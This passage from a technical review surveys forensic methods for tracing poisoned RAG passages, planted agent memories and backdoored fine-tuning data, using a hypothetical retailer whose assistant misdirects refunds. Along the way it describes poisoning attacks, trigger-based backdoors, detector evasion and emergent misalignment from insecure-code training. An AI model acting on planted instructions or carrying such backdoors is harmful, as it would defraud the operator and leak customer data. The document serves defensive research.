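| Poisoned passages missed | 11–23% | 0–3.2%, but 54–87% for refusal attacks | Up to about 1% |
| Innocent passages flagged | About 1–2.5% | 0.4–2.7% | Up to 3% |
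| Cost for each bad answer | 96–645 seconds | At least one judge request per passage | About 2 seconds on eight GPUs, and at most $0.0004 in fees |

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RAGOrigin worked. These attackers padded the poison with relevant genuine text, combined it with poison for another question, or added strings chosen to lower two of RAGOrigin's three scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found nearly all the poison and flagged at most 4 per cent of unpoisoned texts. It also did well when two poisoned texts had to appear together, which is surprising because its third score considers each text alone. Each of those texts began with the targeted question, so the two similarity scores may have been enough to detect them.

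*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) provides some outside evidence for these results. It tested RAGForensics and RAGOrigin on 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned, using a local model with about 3 billion parameters. RAGOrigin found nearly all the poisoned passages and flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones. RAGForensics found 96 per cent but flagged 13 per cent of the clean ones, so an operator who uses a small model as the judge could lose many good documents. The passages came from data that RAGOrigin's developers had released, so RAGOrigin was tested on familiar material.

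Both methods also depend on honest reports. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong so that the operator deletes the documents it drew on. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review the result before the operator deletes anything.

### Finding the words responsible

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which estimates how strongly individual tokens influence the model's output and uses this to find the attacker's intended answer inside the poisoned documents. At the retailer, that answer would be the strange account number. TRACE doesn't need a reported wrong answer, so an operator could in principle run it on live requests and catch the PDF before a clerk notices missing refunds.

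This is harder than tracing a known error, because a correct answer also depends heavily on a few tokens, such as the digits of the real account. TRACE reportedly detected poison better than RAGForensics and took less time per question when both used the same models. That comparison doesn't show whether TRACE is better than RAGOrigin.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that starts from a logged question and answer, identifies the responsible passage, and then looks for the run of characters that best explains the output. If somebody has inserted one false sentence into a valid refund policy, the retailer could remove that sentence and keep the rest of the policy.

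### Recording sources at ingestion

The methods so far infer responsibility after a bad answer. An operator who keeps provenance records can instead look up where a suspect passage came from. RAGtrap creates such a record for each passage as it enters the store, listing the passage's web address, its supplier, the time and a content hash. A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that nobody has altered the record.

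RAGtrap keeps one index that maps hashes to records and another that maps suppliers to passages. If the retailer suspects a passage, the system computes its hash and looks up the supplier. If the retailer decides the supplier is compromised, the system deletes every passage from that supplier and refuses new ones. Summaries that the assistant has already written from those passages need separate treatment.

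In tests by Kapelinski and Kreutz, a lookup took about 79 microseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds per passage for RAGForensics and 64.5 milliseconds for RAGOrigin. They also built 206 documents that each mixed honest passages with three poisoned ones. Deleting whole documents removed all 618 poisoned passages but also 672 honest ones. Revoking the attacker as a source removed only the poisoned passages.

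The separation is this clean because of how the test was designed. The dataset did not record who supplied each passage, so Kapelinski and Kreutz used the existing poison labels to assign all the poisoned passages to one attacker. A real source may supply both poisoned and honest passages. For example, if somebody breaks into a supplier's website and changes one page, revoking the supplier also removes its honest pages.

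The lookup fails if the investigator's copy of a passage differs by even one byte from the stored version. When the researchers altered each suspect passage with a 30 per cent probability, the share they could trace fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The retailer can avoid such mismatches by logging which passages the assistant retrieves and reading the suspect passages back from the store. RAGtrap also returns no result if two suppliers provided identical text.

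RAGtrap can't identify which passage or source is bad. The signature only shows where a passage came from, and a poisoned PDF gets a valid signature like any other document. The retailer still needs a method such as RAGOrigin, or an alert clerk, to flag the first suspicious passage. The records then help the retailer find whatever else came from the same source.

### Poison that looks like company policy

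Ahad and colleagues argue that inspecting a document's content fails when the attacker writes the document to look like legitimate policy. This criticism applies most directly to filters that look for suspicious text. The judge in RAGForensics is given the bad output and looks for a passage that encourages it, so it might flag a false policy that instructs an agent to print customer numbers, even if the wording looks official. But its failures on refusal attacks show that the text it examines can mislead a judge even when it has the bad output.

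RAGOrigin could have trouble with such documents for a different reason. Two of its three scores are higher for documents that are unusually similar to one question, which helps it find poison aimed at that question. But a false policy that covers every report may be no more similar to a particular request than the genuine policies around it.

Counterfactual Composition Testing found most of the false policies because replay doesn't depend on how a document looks. TracLLM's group scores could also handle two copies of the same policy, which a test that removes one document at a time would miss. But TracLLM searches only the passages already in the context.

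Replay still can't show whether a document is legitimate. If the finance team really had changed its refund account, removing its announcement of the change would alter the assistant's behaviour just as removing the poisoned PDF does. The retailer has to ask the finance team whose account it is.

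## Which memory writes caused an agent's bad action?

The retailer's policy documents all came from outside the assistant, so a careful operator can record who supplied each one. But the assistant writes its own memories, so when it reads an e-mail and saves "refunds go to account 4471", the entry may not mention the e-mail. Later sessions may reword the entry or merge it with the genuine refund policy, and then word-for-word search and hash lookups like RAGtrap's can fail to find it.

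The assistant may also act on the entry weeks after saving it, when the company no longer has logs of that session. By then, other entries may be poisoned too. The agents that Ahad and colleagues attacked saved their reports to the shared store after every session, so later agents read those reports alongside the planted policy. In tests with 14 documents and four models, the rate of harmless output fell on average to 19 per cent of its starting level within five sessions and was still at that level after 20.

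### Companies that plant memories

Microsoft (2026) documented attempts to plant memories in AI assistants outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. They were contained in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar share links. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary and also instructed the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the trend to free tools, including a software package with ready-made code for the buttons.

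These figures count attempts. Microsoft reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It gives a hypothetical example of serious harm, in which a finance chief signs a cloud contract weeks after clicking such a button. The 31 companies in this research planted the prompts, and Microsoft doesn't describe any victim retraining a model. The research therefore doesn't support Ahad and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that 31 organisations are stuck retraining their models while the poison stays in memory.

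Evidence of the source can survive outside the memory. The saved entry may contain little more than a company's name, but the link that created it contains the whole prompt. Microsoft recommends searching e-mails, Teams messages and records of clicked links for assistants' web addresses combined with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Its sample queries cover a week of events, or 30 days if the investigator searches the raw data. If a memory first causes harm after six weeks, the record of the click that created it could already be gone.

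### How MemAudit scores an entry

If the source is gone, the retailer can still find out which entry caused the harm. *MemAudit* starts from the record of one or more harmful events. If that record doesn't list the entries the agent retrieved, the investigator runs the same retrieval again. The method then gives every entry two scores.

The *counterfactual memory influence score* applies leave-one-out testing to each memory entry *m*:

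CMIS(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y′)

Here q is the query, y is the original output and y′ is the output without *m*. The harm score h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, so an entry scores 1 if removing it stops the harm. The method sums these scores over all harmful events.

The *structural anomaly score* is higher for entries that contradict others on the same subject:

CAS(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

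The sum covers each neighbouring entry *n*. The similarity, sim, comes from embeddings, and the weight, w, comes from a small language model trained to recognise contradictions. The idea is that ordinary memories of a subject mostly agree, so a false one stands out.

MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale and adds them, weighting the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. The investigator scores all the events against the same unchanged store, then removes the top-ranked entries in one batch, because deleting entries along the way would make the results depend on the order of the events. The formula only ranks the entries, so the investigator still has to choose how many to delete.

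Suppose the assistant has three memories about refunds. Entry A, the poisoned one, gives the account as 4471. Entry B gives finance's real account, 2093, and entry C records a refund correctly sent there last month. In this invented example, A contradicts B and C with a weight of 0.9 each, and its similarity is 0.8 to B and 0.7 to C. A's structural score is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.35. B and C agree, so each scores only for its contradiction with A, which gives 0.72 for B and 0.63 for C. Dividing by the highest score gives 1 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.47 for C, and A is the only entry whose removal stops the harm.

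Now suppose C is instead a note saying that the assistant sent fourteen refunds to 4471 "as usual". Either A or C is now enough to misdirect a refund, so every influence score is zero. B now differs most from the other two. If its similarity is 0.8 to A and 0.7 to C, it gets the structural score that A had before.

| Entry | Combined score if only A is poisoned | Combined score if A and C are poisoned |
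|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.21 |
| B | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.21 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| C | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.19 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.19 |

If the retailer removed the top entry in the second case, it would delete the correct account number and keep both poisoned entries.

### How well MemAudit works

The experiments use MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation with the agent. In a question-answering task, the planted memories make the agent give shifted answer labels whenever a question contains the word "food". In the other task, the agent RAP shops on a simulated website, and the memories redirect requests for toothbrushes to one product. Poisoned entries make up 20 per cent of the memory store in the first task and 15 per cent in the second. The table gives attack success rates.

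| Entries removed | Questions, GPT-4o | Questions, DeepSeek | RAP, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 83.3% |
| Random | 74% | 70% | 87.3% |
| Most often retrieved | 67% | 73% | 69.2% |
| Most contradictory to nearest neighbours | 58% | 77% | 78.3% |
| Highest influence score | 32% | 28% | 48.3% |
| Highest structural score | 46% | 49% | 47.2% |
| Highest combined score | 0% | 10% | 0% |

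The simpler baselines removed the same number of entries as *MemAudit*, so its advantage comes from which entries it chose. Using either of its scores alone left at least a quarter of the attacks working. The 10 per cent figure for DeepSeek is uncertain, because a later analysis in the same paper gives 0 per cent for the same share of poison.

Success also depends heavily on setting the weight to 0.6. With GPT-4o on the questions, the attack success rate was still 34 per cent at a weight of 0.4 and 29 per cent at 0.8. In the RAP task, the rates at those weights were 36 and 31 per cent. The paper compares the weights on the same two tasks it uses for its main results, so it is hard to know whether 0.6 would suit a different store. The retailer couldn't tune the weight without a set of attacks for which it already knew which memory writes were responsible.

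An attack success rate of zero doesn't show that the repaired agent still does its job. A RAP run counts as harmful only if the agent buys the attacker's product, so an agent that bought nothing would also score zero. On the questions, the harm score counts only the shifted labels, so an ordinary wrong answer would count as harmless.

MemAudit fails abruptly when the share of poisoned entries gets too high. In the paper's density analysis, it removed the attack completely on the questions when 20 per cent of entries were poisoned. At 25 per cent, the attack success rate after the audit was 60 per cent for GPT-4o, 40 for GPT-4o-mini and 70 for DeepSeek. In the RAP task, the success rate after the audit rose from zero at 15 per cent poison to between 80 and 87 per cent at 24 per cent poison. The paper's explanation is that poisoned entries support one another and no longer look unusual, as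 in the second version of the refund example.

The retailer wouldn't know what share of its memory was poisoned, so it couldn't tell in advance whether the audit would work. Removing entries in groups, as TracLLM does with documents, might reveal a cluster that removing them one at a time misses, but the experiments don't include this.

### Estimating risk before the agent acts

An audit cannot prevent refunds that the agent has already sent. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify a dangerous memory before the agent acts on it. Replaying a task once for every retrieved entry would be too slow for a live agent, so they run replays in advance and train a model to predict the results.

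For each training example, the researchers restore a recorded run to the point just before an action and continue it twice, once with the original memories and once with one memory changed. A language model rewrites that memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The researchers then check whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack stopped, whether a policy violation stopped, and whether a failed task now succeeded. They repeat this three times and take the majority result. They train a model with 7 billion parameters to predict these four results from the request, the agent's steps so far and the retrieved memories.

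In live use, an entry's risk is the highest of the four predictions. If the risk reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the entry before the agent acts.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard found between 55 and 73 per cent of the harmful memories on three benchmarks when it was allowed to flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, found between 40 and 56 per cent. But on the hardest benchmark, only about 4 per cent of the retrieved entries were harmful, which implies that only about one in five flagged entries would be harmful. DriftGuard did worse on every benchmark without the agent's earlier steps, because the same memory can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another.

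False alarms do less damage when the system rewrites entries than when it deletes them. In a separate test of three attacks on three benchmarks, DriftGuard cut attack success rates from 20–77 per cent to 3–6 per cent, and the agents completed more of their tasks. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay was roughly 20 times slower. But a list in which only one entry in five contributed to the bad action is just a starting point for an investigator, and the retailer would still have to test the top-ranked entries by replay.

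Pan and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, using labelled examples that a new operator might not have. They warn that the rewriting may not be safe in unfamiliar settings or against new attacks. Their training replays also change one memory at a time, so if either of two entries is enough to cause the bad action, both can be labelled harmless.

### Looking for a pattern of tool calls

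Checking only the order of the agent's tool calls takes much less work. If the agent can get an attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, the log must show a memory lookup before the message that sends data to that address. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found this sequence in all 289 successful attacks that met that condition, across 87 scenarios.

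An earlier version of the paper recommended using the sequence as a first filter for attacks. The current version withdraws that advice because agents also look things up before sending legitimate e-mails. In tests of 13 models, between 24.7 and 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions contained the sequence. If 1 per cent of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85 per cent of alerts would be correct. Some models that never carried out the attack still produced the sequence every time. Checking for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to other businesses, and combining the two checks still flagged 45 per cent.

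The retailer's assistant might not produce the sequence of a memory lookup followed by a payment, because its memory system may add entries to the context without the agent calling a memory tool. An operator can fix this by logging these retrievals, which Leong notes standard monitoring formats already allow for. The log would still need to identify the retrieved entries, because a lookup followed by a payment doesn't show that the lookup supplied the account number. The agent might have read a harmless entry and got the number elsewhere.

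The three approaches therefore need different records.

| Method | When it runs | What it needs to observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemAudit* | After a known harmful output | The query, output, memory store and retrieved entries, with a way to replay the agent | Poisoned entries that support one another |
| DriftGuard | Before each action | The request, the agent's steps so far and the retrieved entries, plus past runs to replay for training | Joint effects and unfamiliar attacks |
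| Tool-call sequence | During or after a session | A timed log of tool calls that includes memory lookups | Memories that the system adds without a tool call |

### Labels that last across sessions

Even when one of these methods finds the right entry, the retailer may not know where it came from. A provenance label can preserve that information if it stays with the entry. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, an earlier defence that labels outside text as untrusted and restricts how it can influence the agent. Within a single session, it blocked 99 of the 101 attacks that gave a usable result. But FIDES keeps its labels only until the session ends. When the agents retrieved the saved document in a later session, the label was missing in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

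Their alternative stores the label in the database with the entry, marking each uploaded document as external. When an agent later retrieves the document, a filter uses text patterns to remove instructions to include particular data fields. The method blocked 107 of 110 attacks.

That result also depends on the filter, because the label blocks nothing by itself. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reword the instruction to get past the filter. They also describe failures on health records with gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-7B, in which the labels lasted and the filter removed the instructions, but the models still included patient identifiers. gpt-oss-20b did the same in the cases that Counterfactual Composition Testing missed.

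An "external" label narrows the search but doesn't identify the source. The retailer would also want to know the sender, the session, the time and which entries the assistant had read when it wrote the new one. The list of entries matters because summaries can lose the label. If an agent summarises an external document and saves the result, the system treats the summary as internal, even if it contains the poison. Ahad and colleagues identify this problem but don't solve it.

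One possible fix is to give each new entry the label of everything the agent had read in that session. But the refund assistant reads customers' e-mails every day, so almost all its memories would soon be labeled external, and the label would no longer help find the bad one. Recording each entry's specific sources avoids this, although the record may still include texts that the assistant read but that had no effect on the entry.

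A simpler scheme that labels text only by where it entered the system would mislabel prompts planted by the buttons that Microsoft found. These buttons put the prompt in the user's own input box, so the system would record it as the user's instruction. To make the resulting memory traceable, the system must also record that a link filled in the prompt.

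## Which training examples caused a learned behaviour?

If component swapping shows that the fault is in the fine-tuned weights, the retailer has to search its fine-tuning examples, say 6,000 past cases that include the sixty false tickets.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without one ticket and replay the refund request. This is leave-one-out testing again, but each test now takes a whole training run. If a run takes an hour, testing every ticket takes 250 days. Even then, the tests might find nothing, because the remaining false tickets could still produce the behaviour when one is removed. Testing every pair of tickets would take about 18 million runs.

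*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, notes that even approximate versions of this test require hundreds of retraining runs. Investigators therefore usually use the existing model to calculate an *influence score*, which estimates how much a training example raised or lowered the probability of an output.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one output would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output, so a lower loss means a more probable output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

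I(z, y) = −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training example, and y is the harmful output together with its prompt.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction.
- ∇L(y) is the same thing for the harmful output.
- H is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows large movements in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small ones where it rises steeply.
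- The raised T means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

A negative result means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on y, so z made the harmful output more probable.

The derivation starts from model weights that minimise the average training loss, where the gradient is zero. Giving z slightly more weight in that average moves the minimum. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition shows that the model weights move by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of extra weight on z, and multiplying by ∇L(y) gives the resulting change in the loss on y. Removing z from a set of n examples changes its weight by −1/n.

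This reasoning assumes a single minimum and a tiny change in the examples' weight. But a neural network's loss has many minima, training often stops before reaching any of them, and removing sixty tickets together isn't a tiny change. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian also has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Kowal and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC.

### TracIn

TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out the Hessian and follows the training run instead. At each saved checkpoint, an investigator multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the harmful output, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The investigator then multiplies this sum by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and adds up the answers for all the checkpoints:

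TracIn(z, y) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(wₜ, z) · ∇L(wₜ, y)

Here wₜ are the weights at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate there. A positive score means that training on z made y more probable, so the sign convention is the reverse of the influence function's.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient for the misdirected refund is (1, 2). At one checkpoint, three tickets would get these scores:

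| Ticket | Gradient | Product with (1, 2) | Score | Effect on the misdirected refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.4 | More probable |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | None |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | −0.15 | Less probable |

One training step on ticket A changes the weights by −0.1 × (2, 1), or (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the loss on the misdirected refund by about 0.4, which makes that output about 1.5 times as likely. A step on ticket C makes the same output about 14 per cent less likely.

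The Hessian can change these conclusions. Suppose the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so that H⁻¹ divides the first number in each gradient by four. The products for A, B and C become 2.5, 0.75 and −1.875. Ticket B, which had no effect under TracIn, now appears to have encouraged the misdirected refund.

TracIn needs several checkpoints because gradients change during training. Once the model has learned the false tickets, its loss on them is low and their gradients may be close to zero. An investigator with only the final weights could then give the false tickets low scores, even though they caused the behaviour earlier in the run.

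### Clearing innocent groups

Scoring examples individually worked badly when Shan and colleagues tried it on image classifiers in 2022. On a set of 50,000 images, less than 69 per cent of the examples that influence functions flagged were poisoned (precision), and they flagged less than 69 per cent of the poisoned examples (recall). On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

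Poison Forensics tests groups of training examples. It first calculates how the model's last layer would have to change to forget each example, that is, to give every possible label the same probability for it. Poisoned and innocent examples tend to require different changes, so a clustering algorithm can use these changes to divide the examples into two groups.

The investigator then tests each group by fine-tuning a copy of the model to forget that group while keeping its answers on the rest of the training data. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as the original model was, the attack didn't depend on that group. The investigator rules out the group, divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test. When the investigator can't rule out any more groups, the remaining examples are the suspected poison.

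This avoids the problem with leave-one-out testing because, if the sixty false tickets fall into the same group, the model unlearns them together and the attack fails.

Shan and colleagues tried six attacks. In three, the attacker changed both the images and their labels. In the other three, the attacker changed the data but left the labels correct, which makes the poison harder to notice. The table gives averages over 1,000 traces of each attack, with ranges for attacks tested on two datasets.

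| Attack | Labels | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | False | 50,000 and 1.3 million | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% | 11–143 |
| Trojan | False | 2.6 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | False | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| BP | Correct | 50,000 and 1.3 million | 98.4–99.3% | 96.8–97.4% | 19–202 |
| WitchBrew | Correct | 50,000 and 1.3 million | 99.1–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% | 21–194 |
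| Malware backdoor | Correct | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In the physical attack, wearing a particular pair of glasses triggers the backdoor in a face-recognition model. The method missed about 3 per cent of the poisoned photographs, but these seem to have contributed little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues repeated the attack without the missed photographs, its success rate fell by only 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent when they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

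They also tested the method against four countermeasures that an attacker who knew about it might use. The most effective one reduced the method's precision and recall by less than 4 per cent.

These results are for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model produces a long series of tokens, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to give every possible answer to a refund ticket the same probability. The test also requires fine-tuning on the full training set for each group, which is feasible with the retailer's 6,000 tickets but not with a developer's trillions of pretraining tokens.

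In federated learning, participants keep their data private, so the investigator has to look for a malicious participant instead of a poisoned example. Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics to trace which participants carried out an attack after someone finds an input that the shared model misclassifies. They prove that it can separate malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and they tested it on five datasets, including against attacks designed to evade it. If several retailers trained a refund model together, they could use FLForensics to identify which company's contribution to remove, and that company would then have to search its own tickets for the poisoned examples.

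### Why gradients work poorly in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that gradients with respect to the weights are a poor guide to which training examples caused a behaviour in a large language model. One example's effect is spread thinly over billions of weights, so noise can easily hide it. An individual weight also has no clear connection to any fact or behaviour, and storing a full gradient for every training example takes a lot of memory.

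A response's length can also distort the scores. Li and colleagues found that short responses tend to have larger gradients, because an example's gradient is the average of the gradients for its tokens. Suppose a short ticket in the two-weight model has the gradient (4, 0). Its dot product with (1, 2) is 4, so it gets the same TracIn score as ticket A, although its direction is less similar to that of (1, 2) than ticket A's is.

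Cosine similarity corrects for this by comparing only the directions of two gradients. It gives ticket A a score of 0.8 and the short ticket about 0.45. In one test, Li and colleagues tried to find 250 harmful examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 for Llama-2-7B. Only 3.5 per cent of the examples in TracIn's top ten were harmful, compared with 90 per cent for LESS, a gradient method that uses cosine similarity. Across LESS's top 250, the share fell to 24 per cent.

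### RepT

Li and colleagues propose a method called RepT, short for Representation Gradient Tracing, which works with the model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes text. RepT describes each training example with two such lists:

- the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which shows how that state would have to change to make the response more probable.

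RepT joins the two lists, does the same for the harmful output, and uses the cosine similarity between the results as the influence score. To choose a layer, the investigator runs a small set of examples through the model and looks for the point where the hidden states change most from one layer to the next.

The backdoor test used 5,000 instruction-following examples, 5 per cent of them poisoned. Each poisoned prompt started with the trigger "TY", and its response had an altered sentiment. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked more than 99 per cent of the time in all three models tested. Li and colleagues then ranked the training examples with each method and measured what share of the top 250 were poisoned. For RepT, the share was between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent. For the gradient methods, it was between 4 and 8 per cent, about the same as choosing examples at random.

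RepT also traced false facts well. In one test, 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples wrongly gave the symbol for silver as Na, and in another they replaced Canada with Korea. Of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest, between 88 and 98 per cent were false. The best gradient method reached 53 per cent, although influence functions did much better in the top ten, reaching 97.5 per cent in one case.

RepT can also score the individual tokens of a training example, and in a silver example it highlighted "Na". At the retailer, these scores could show that the account number in a false ticket was responsible, rather than the customer's complaint. On Llama-2-7B, RepT took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. Influence functions ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter version.

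The backdoor test was probably easy for RepT, though, because "TY" appeared at the start of both the poisoned prompts and the test prompts. RepT compares what the model has read as well as how it should respond, so it may have found the poison partly by matching this shared opening. A harder test would include unpoisoned examples that also start with the trigger. The retailer is likely to have such examples, because if a product code triggers the backdoor, most of the tickets that mention the code could still be genuine.

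### Tracing a trait

The methods so far start from one harmful output, which suits the retailer because it has a particular refund to explain. But some learned behaviour is much broader. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. A model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice about everyday life, although its training examples contain no such advice.

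Tracing a single harmful answer can be misleading because its gradient also reflects incidental wording. In one of Kowal and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

Concept Influence replaces the gradient for the output with the gradient for a trait. The investigator first chooses a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to the trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The number to explain is how strongly the model's hidden state points in that direction:

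f(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the hidden state for the text x, and v is the direction for the trait. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function. For the answer about revenge, Concept Influence identified training examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. In each dataset, half the examples were benign and half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. Concept Influence separated the two kinds of example better than ordinary influence functions in every domain and for both traits. The researchers confirmed the rankings by retraining. Concept Influence takes about as long as an influence function, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, plus the time needed to approximate the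 Hessian. A simpler probe-based method was 20 times faster but sometimes failed when the training examples had little obvious connection to the trait.

These datasets are much easier to detect than sixty false tickets among 6,000 because half their examples are misaligned. The investigator also has to know which trait to look for. A direction for "evil" is unlikely to help find the tickets from which a model learned one wrong account number.

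Kowal and colleagues tried to solve this problem on a small scale. They gave a 33-million-parameter story-writing model a backdoor that produced hostile text after a deployment tag. They then compared the internal features of the original and backdoored models, picked out the features that the backdoor training had added, and used them in place of a known trait. The scores separated poisoned examples from ordinary ones well, without any prior information about the trigger or the hostile text. It isn't clear whether this would work in a model hundreds of times larger, or with a less conspicuous behaviour.

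### Follow the Gradient

If gradients are as uninformative as Li and colleagues' backdoor test suggests, they shouldn't link insecure code to malicious advice. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), using two models already misaligned by training on insecure code. For each model, they collected harmful answers it gave to questions unrelated to programming, then measured how closely the gradients for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples matched the gradients for those answers.

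The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Mistral model reached 0.865 and the Qwen model 0.604. Before the insecure-code training, the figures for the same models were 0.431 and 0.552, so most of the signal appeared only after the models had become misaligned.

Gradients therefore contain some information about the cause, at least when an investigator averages over many harmful answers. Li and colleagues scored their examples against one output at a time, which may partly explain the difference.

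Even the better result would leave the retailer with a long search. If the AUC for separating its false tickets from its honest ones were 0.865, about 800 of the 5,940 honest tickets would rank above each false one on average. If the AUC were 0.604, about 2,350 would.

The scores also depend on which model supplies the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues used the Qwen model to trace the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure examples usually scored higher. Using Mistral to trace Qwen's answers gave an AUC of 0.832, nearly as good as using Mistral to trace its own. A company that has lost access to the affected model can't safely assume that a substitute will produce a similar ranking.

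SimpleLoRIF is a form of gradient comparison that needs less computation. It leaves out the Hessian, calculates gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Reddy and colleagues used it to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

They used these scores to remove the 20 per cent of Tulu 3 that most resembled unsafe answers from another dataset. Jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, then succeeded 37 per cent of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7 per cent against one trained on everything. The paper reports this as a 22 per cent reduction, relative to the original rate. Removing the same amount of data at random didn't help. The removed data amounted to about 188,000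 examples, none of them deliberately poisoned, and much of it looked harmless, including failed attempts to run code and simple arithmetic stories. The experiment shows that SimpleLoRIF is useful for filtering a large dataset, but not that it can identify a few dozen planted examples.

### Which methods work best for which tasks

Each group of researchers designed its own tests, so the results are hard to compare. In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues ran many attribution methods on the same tasks. They found that no method was best on every task, and that simpler tools sometimes did better than attribution.

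For one task, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested how well each method could find them. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores for this task measure how well a method ranks the unsafe examples above the others, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Another task was to find the training examples that had taught a model a false fact. For this task, Jiao and colleagues replaced names, for example changing Microsoft to Google, so that simple word matching would help less.

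| Task | Attribution and similarity methods | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Find unsafe examples | 0.37–0.99 | 0.83 for Wildguard, a safety classifier |
| Find unsafe examples among safe look-alikes | 0.23–0.60 | 0.82 for Wildguard |
| Find the source of a false fact | 50–63% of relevant examples in the top 50, for the best method on each model | 24–31% for keyword search |

Comparing hidden states in an 8-billion-parameter model produced the 0.99, but that method's score fell to 0.59 when Jiao and colleagues added the safe look-alikes. This drop supports the concern about RepT's backdoor test. RepT may cope better because it also uses gradients, but DATE-LM doesn't include it. On the false facts, comparing gradients and comparing hidden states did about equally well in the same model, finding 62.6 and 62.5 per cent of the relevant examples respectively.

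The retailer's problem is closer to tracing a false fact than to finding toxic text. A safety classifier recognises toxic text, but a false refund ticket looks like any other apart from the account number. DATE-LM has no backdoor task, so it doesn't show how any of these methods would handle a false account number that appears only with a particular product code.

Different methods can also give quite different rankings, as Schoenegger and Roth found. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with Concept Influence, which uses the same Hessian, and the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. Running two methods and starting with the tickets that both rank highly may help, but two methods that rely on resemblance could make the same mistake.

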